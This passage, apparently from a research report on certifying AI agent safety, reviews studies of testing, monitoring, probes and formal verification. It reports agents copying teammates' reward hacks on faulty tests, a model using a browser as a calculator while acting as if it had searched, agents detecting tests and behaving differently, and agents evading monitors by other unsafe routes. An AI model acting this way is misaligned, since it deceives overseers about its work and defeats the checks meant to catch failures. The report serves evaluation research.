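Agents can also copy failures from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. They could pass it only by writing code that tricked the test, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running an OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

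Rejecting the cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted, a single planted cheater started the spread. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

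A certificate that limits the chance of any failure can remain valid when agents copy each other's failures, but one that limits the number of failures does not. Suppose 100 agents each fail with probability 0.001 in a first round of tasks. If any of them fails, all the agents see it, and each then fails with probability 0.94 in a second round. Otherwise, the probability stays at 0.001. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in the first round and about 9 in the second. The chance of at least one failure over both rounds is 18%, the same as without copying, because there is nothing to copy until an agent has failed. Safeguards that can see each other's decisions are especially vulnerable, because one mistake can disable them all.

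Small details of the setting can change even the chance of a first failure. Vaid found that adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, made 44% of single agents cheat. A certificate based on the original instructions would not cover the changed ones.

Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy its teammates. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. If those trials were independent, its rate of cheating in this situation is at most 3.5% at δ = 0.05. A tester can test any agent that will work in a group in the same way, by planting a failure and measuring how often the agent repeats it.

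### When different misalignments cancel out

Having several agents can also make up for their individual flaws. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user who can consult k AI systems, none of which fully shares her goals. For example, a doctor might consult systems that each favour one company's drugs. If every company has its own system, these biases can cancel out.

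Let u(a, y) be the user's utility if she takes action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of the developer of system i. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The systems satisfy the market alignment condition if some weighted average of the Uᵢ, plus a constant, is within ε of u for every action and state.

One way to satisfy it is through random errors. Suppose every developer aims for the user's utility and misses at random, so that each Uᵢ(a, y) is an independent draw with an expected value of u(a, y). By Hoeffding's inequality, the simple average of the k systems is off by more than ε for a given action and state with probability at most 2·exp(−2kε²). If there are A actions and Y states, the union bound multiplies this by A·Y. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for k gives

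k = ln(2AY/δ) / (2ε²).

With 10 actions, 100 states and ε = δ = 0.05, 2,120 systems are enough. Multiplying the number of combinations of actions and states by 1,000 raises this only to 3,501. The tolerance ε matters much more. With only 10 systems, the formula gives an ε of 0.73, which is too large to be useful.

When developers compete, this condition gives the user a guarantee. Suppose she tests all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. The developers care about what she does, not about whose system she uses. They are in equilibrium when none can gain by changing only its own system.

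If the user is worse off in equilibrium than she would be with a perfectly aligned system, any developer could get her to choose its system by making it perfectly aligned. Since no developer gains by doing this, each developer's utility, and therefore the weighted average of their utilities, is at least as high in equilibrium as it would be if she used a perfectly aligned system. That average plus the constant is within ε of the user's utility in both cases, so she is at most 2ε worse off in equilibrium. A similar result holds if she consults all the systems, provided that a perfectly aligned one could tell her which action is best.

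Collina and colleagues simulated small markets with up to six systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second system usually brought a clear improvement. But the theorem assumes that developers reach an equilibrium and that the user draws the right conclusions from everything she learns. The researchers acknowledge that both can require unrealistic amounts of computation.

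Another experiment tested whether mixtures of systems come close to a user's values. Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 differently worded prompts and compared the results with its ratings under the original prompt. They repeated this with films, but compared the results with people's average ratings. The best weighted average of these ratings had a squared error 52% lower than the best single prompt for the moral scenarios and 71% lower for the films. On survey questions, mixtures of up to nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

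These results support the idea that a good mixture often exists, but they don't support the formula for k, which relies on the simple average. If the 100 prompts had produced independent errors with a mean of zero, the simple average would have had about a hundredth of a typical prompt's squared error. Instead it performed poorly, and for films it did worse than the best single prompt. The experiments also measured the average error, whereas the theorem requires a bound on the largest error.

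In the handover experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the failures of different models had correlations of 0.75 and 0.82, which is another reason to doubt that errors are independent. As with repeated runs of one agent on the same task, systems whose errors have correlation ρ are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. If misalignments were as strongly correlated as these failures, 2,120 systems would be worth about 1.3 independent ones. The comparison is rough, because systems can fail the same task without having the same wrong goal.

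Averaging does not reduce a bias that every system shares. Suppose all the systems overrate one action by 0.2, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and are right about everything else. Every weighted average has the same error. Adjusting the constant can lower ε to 0.1 by spreading the error evenly across actions, but the user may still lose 0.2 however many systems compete.

Opposed interests, like those of the drug companies, are a better basis for market alignment than random errors, because one company's gain is another's loss. A tester would still have to check that the biases cancel for every action that matters. Even then, the guarantee covers only the user, here the doctor. The market would count as perfectly aligned even if all the systems helped the doctor earn more at the patients' expense, as long as the doctor wanted that.

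## What testing alone cannot show

If the refund agent completes 2,995 trials without a failure, this certifies, at δ = 0.05, that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000 claims from the tested pool. But suppose nearly all claims in that pool have printed receipts, and the agent mishandles every handwritten one. If the company later expands to market stalls, where handwritten receipts are common, the agent may fail on 20% of claims, even though the certificate is still correct for the old pool.

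### Conditions that tests rarely include

Let r be the share of trials in which some condition occurs, such as a handwritten receipt. By the same calculation as for a clean record, the chance that m independent trials all miss it is

(1 − r)ᵐ,

which is at least 1 − mr. As long as mr is small, the tester will therefore probably never see the condition. If r is 1 in 10,000, 1,000 trials miss it 90% of the time, and the 2,995 trials above miss it 74% of the time. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes almost 30,000 trials.

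Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives from this a limit on how accurate any estimate can be. Let s be the condition's share in deployment, and let L be the amount by which the condition raises the agent's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. Imagine two agents that behave identically except under the condition, where only one of them does badly. Their expected losses in deployment differ by at least sL. If the trials miss the condition, both agents produce the same record, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two agents, the expected error is at least

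(sL/4) · (1 − r)ᵐ.

With s = 0.2, L = 1 and 1,000 trials, this is 0.045. A simpler argument gives twice this value. When the records are identical, the errors for the two agents add up to at least sL, so their average is at least sL/2.

This bound is for a passive tester, who draws trials at random from a fixed pool and has no data from deployment. An adaptive tester chooses each trial in the light of earlier results, and for that case Srivastava's bound on the worst-case expected error is only

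(rL/4) · (1 − mr).

In the example this is about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times smaller. The proof places the condition at random among all possible inputs, so every trial has the same chance r of hitting it, however cleverly the tester chooses. But this also makes the condition equally rare in deployment, on average, and the proof requires a deployment with far more possible inputs than the tester can try. The proof therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester would overlook handwritten receipts. Srivastava has to add a cryptographic assumption to get a condition that is common in deployment but practically impossible for an adaptive tester to find. Srivastava acknowledges that all these bounds concern worst-case constructions and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

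A tester who wants complete certainty (δ = 0) may have to reject some aligned agents, even when the agents are very simple. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers an agent that receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above some threshold. The agent counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. If the tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, agents with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical answers, so a tester who never certifies a misaligned agent has to reject both. With n tests, the aligned agents rejected in this way can cover a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. However, the proof sets the pass mark (here 0.05) after the tester has chosen the tests. A tester who already knows the mark can try 0.05 itself, which separates the two agents in one trial. Agarwal also points out that statistical certificates remain possible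 for testers who accept a δ above 0.

### Drawing the tests from deployment

The coverage problem mostly disappears if the tests come from the same source as the deployed tasks. A condition that makes up 20% of deployment would then have a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 14 random trials.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the direction right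 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

The largest error for that model concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer with a target of 10 per 100,000 could have certified the model with a very small δ and still been wrong, because δ covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

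Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of a coding agent's tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to the network. Another model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, and picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the second model picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

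Old conversations can't represent uses that don't exist yet, such as those that a new tool makes possible. Tests based on them can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%. Outside testers usually have no access to recent conversations. The average forecast error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

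### Measuring after release

The way people use an agent can change, so the tester can keep measuring after release. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that goes off when the average loss since release clearly exceeds its earlier level by more than a set tolerance.

People need to check only a few of the cases. A model labels the rest, and the checked cases make it possible to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the model labels 3% of the unchecked cases as failures. Among the checked cases, it labels 2% as failures, while people label 5% as failures. The corrected estimate is 3% + (5% − 2%) = 6%. Zhang and colleagues use such estimates to calculate a lower limit on the average loss that, like the score in the sequential test, is valid at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes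 off when this limit crosses the threshold. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however bad the labelling model is.

This δ limits the chance of stopping a good agent but not the chance of missing a bad one, so the absence of an alarm does not certify an agent. To certify one, the tester would need an upper limit on its failure rate, which similar methods can provide, and would have to check that this limit stays below the target.

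A failure rate averaged over all the weeks since release also changes slowly when an agent gets worse. If an agent fails 1% of the time for 100 weeks and then 11% of the time, the average takes another 100 weeks to reach 6%. A separate test of recent weeks would detect the change sooner, but still only after any harm had happened.

A monitor can try to prevent harm by blocking unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes such monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but the guarantees that monitoring provides cover only single steps or short sequences. In one of the studies, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

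### Agents that the tests cannot tell apart

Two agents can behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about such pairs from three premises:

- The tester observes the agent in only finitely many situations.
- An agent's behaviour can depend on cues that are related to whether the situation is a test.
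- The possible agents include two that behave identically in every tested situation but differ in others.

It follows that no test limited to those situations can determine which of the two agents the tester has.

The proof is short because the third premise assumes that the pair exists. The theorem does not establish whether developers would ever train such a pair, and Santos-Grueiro says it is not a universal impossibility result. Stronger assumptions about the agent can rule such pairs out. For example, a few answers about known features were enough to guarantee good behaviour everywhere for the rational agents that Brown and colleagues studied.

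A certificate only has to show that the agent fails rarely enough in deployment, so the tester doesn't need to identify the agent. Two agents that agree on every trial in a large random sample from deployment can still differ, but probably only in rare situations.

Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. All the test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Five random deployment runs would have had a 96% chance of exposing the second agent, which 100,000 test runs failed to do. An agent could also pass the tests and then fail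 without any strategy, if it had simply learned to rely on guardrails.

The paper also limits how much behaviour can change. Let I be the amount of information that the agent's observations carry about whether a situation is a test, measured in natural units, with tests and deployment equally likely. If I is zero, the observations give no clue. The probability of any given behaviour then differs between tests and deployment by at most

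√(2I).

The same limit applies to the failure rate if failure depends only on what the agent observes and does. To keep the difference below 0.001, *I* must be below 0.0000005.

Ordinary tests fall far short of this. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It recognised at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. These rates imply that I is at least about 0.56. At that value, the formula gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out. Simulated deployments were much harder to recognise. The model classified them as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. But this doesn't prove that I is small, because a better classifier might find cues that this one missed.

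### What access to the internals costs

A tester who can see the agent's internal workings may be able to detect a condition directly with a probe, a classifier that reads the agent's internal state. To measure the quality of a probe, Srivastava adds the share of cases with the condition that it flags to the share of cases without the condition that it correctly leaves unflagged, and subtracts 1. Call the result g. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for guessing. According to Srivastava's theorem, the tester can estimate the expected loss in deployment to within ε, with error probability δ, from

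m = 18·ln(12/δ) / (g²ε²)

samples from deployment and the same number from the test pool. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case, g is 0.8. With ε = δ = 0.05, the tester needs 61,658 samples of each kind. The formula does not contain r, so the cost doesn't depend on how rare the condition is in the tests.

The theorem applies only if the tester has independent samples from deployment and knows how accurate the probe is, and if the condition is either present or absent. The first assumption removes most of the benefit. A tester who has samples from deployment and can score the outcomes doesn't need a probe, because averaging 738 scores gives the same precision by Hoeffding's inequality.

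The proof also adjusts the measured losses for the probe's errors with a formula that is generally wrong unless the probe is perfect. Suppose the condition occurs in 10% of cases, and the agent always fails when it does and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 10%, but with the 90% probe the method estimates 1.2%, however many samples the tester collects.

The method does work for estimating how common the condition is in deployment, which takes ln(2/δ)/(2g²ε²) deployment samples, or 1,153 in the example. This estimate is useful when outcomes in deployment are hard to score but the agent's internal states are easy to record. The tester can then stage the condition and measure how often the agent fails under it. If the condition occurs in at most 25% of deployed cases and the agent fails in at most 1% of staged ones, the condition adds at most 0.25 percentage points to the failure rate,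 provided the staged cases resemble the real ones. The δ for this bound is the sum of the δs of the two measurements. But a tester can't build a probe for a condition nobody has thought of.

### Limits on proof

A proof can cover every input, including those that no test contains. Several theorems limit what a general method of proof can achieve. The newest of them uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random bits almost certainly has a complexity close to a million.

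*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) represents a single interaction as a string x, made up of the input, the agent's output and the rule that the output must satisfy. The verifier is a fixed formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. The paper shows that, when n is large enough, this theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with its rule, and the Kolmogorov complexity of x is greater than n".

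Suppose the theory could prove such a statement for n = 1 million. A program could then search the theory's proofs until it found one for a statement of this form, and print the x in that statement. The program only has to contain the theory's rules and the number n, which might take 10,000 bits. The complexity of x would then be at most 10,000, although the theory has proved that it is greater than a million.

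Proving that an interaction complies with a rule can be easy even when the interaction is complex. Suppose the rule is that no refund may exceed $100, and an interaction records a claim with a million random characters and a refund of $40. The random characters make the interaction extremely complex, but checking the rule only means comparing two numbers. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. The difficulty lies in proving that an interaction is complex, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be impossible beyond some level.

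Even if the conclusion were right, it would mean only that any fixed verifier misses some compliant interactions. It would not prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe.

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses this theorem to show that no algorithm can certify every sufficiently general AI system. A single fixed system with finitely many states can still be checked in principle.

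Agarwal points out that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. The obstacle for them is computing time. Checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, too many to test. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that general guarantees of alignment are out of reach, but agrees that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

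Certificates are also harder to maintain for a system that modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can predict, for every such system, whether its next version will still be safe. A developer could avoid this problem by allowing only changes that come with a proof of safety, but would then have to reject some safe changes because nobody can prove them safe.

### Systems built to carry proofs

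Designers don't need a verification method that works for every system if they build a system that is easy to verify. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes starting from components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Its example is a neural network built from layers that each take a fixed amount of computation. The network always finishes, however many layers the designer adds. Good behaviour is harder to preserve, because layers that are harmless separately can produce a harmful answer together.

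It is easier to prove something about the ordinary code around the network, such as the code that enforces the refund agent's payment limit. If the agent has no other way to pay, a proof about those few lines covers every possible refund claim, including those with handwritten receipts.

Hasan suggests that an agent attach a proof to each output and that a simple program check the proof. The checker only has to reject outputs without a valid proof, so it may reject some compliant ones. For the refund agent, the proof might show that the amount matches the order and that nobody has refunded the order before. The records the proof relies on must be correct, since a valid proof based on a forged receipt would still lead to a wrongful refund.

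The methods fast enough to check neural networks are often inconclusive. Agarwal trained a tiny network to keep its output above a safety threshold for a square region of inputs. A fast checker that never certifies a false claim could prove this for a smaller square covering 49% of the region, but not for one covering 64%.

Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They say the main bottleneck is translating what people want into a formal rule, a problem that also affects the choice of requirements for testing. When language models translated ordinary-language descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Many of the wrong translations were still valid in form, so a verifier could prove that an agent follows a rule without detecting that the rule is wrong.
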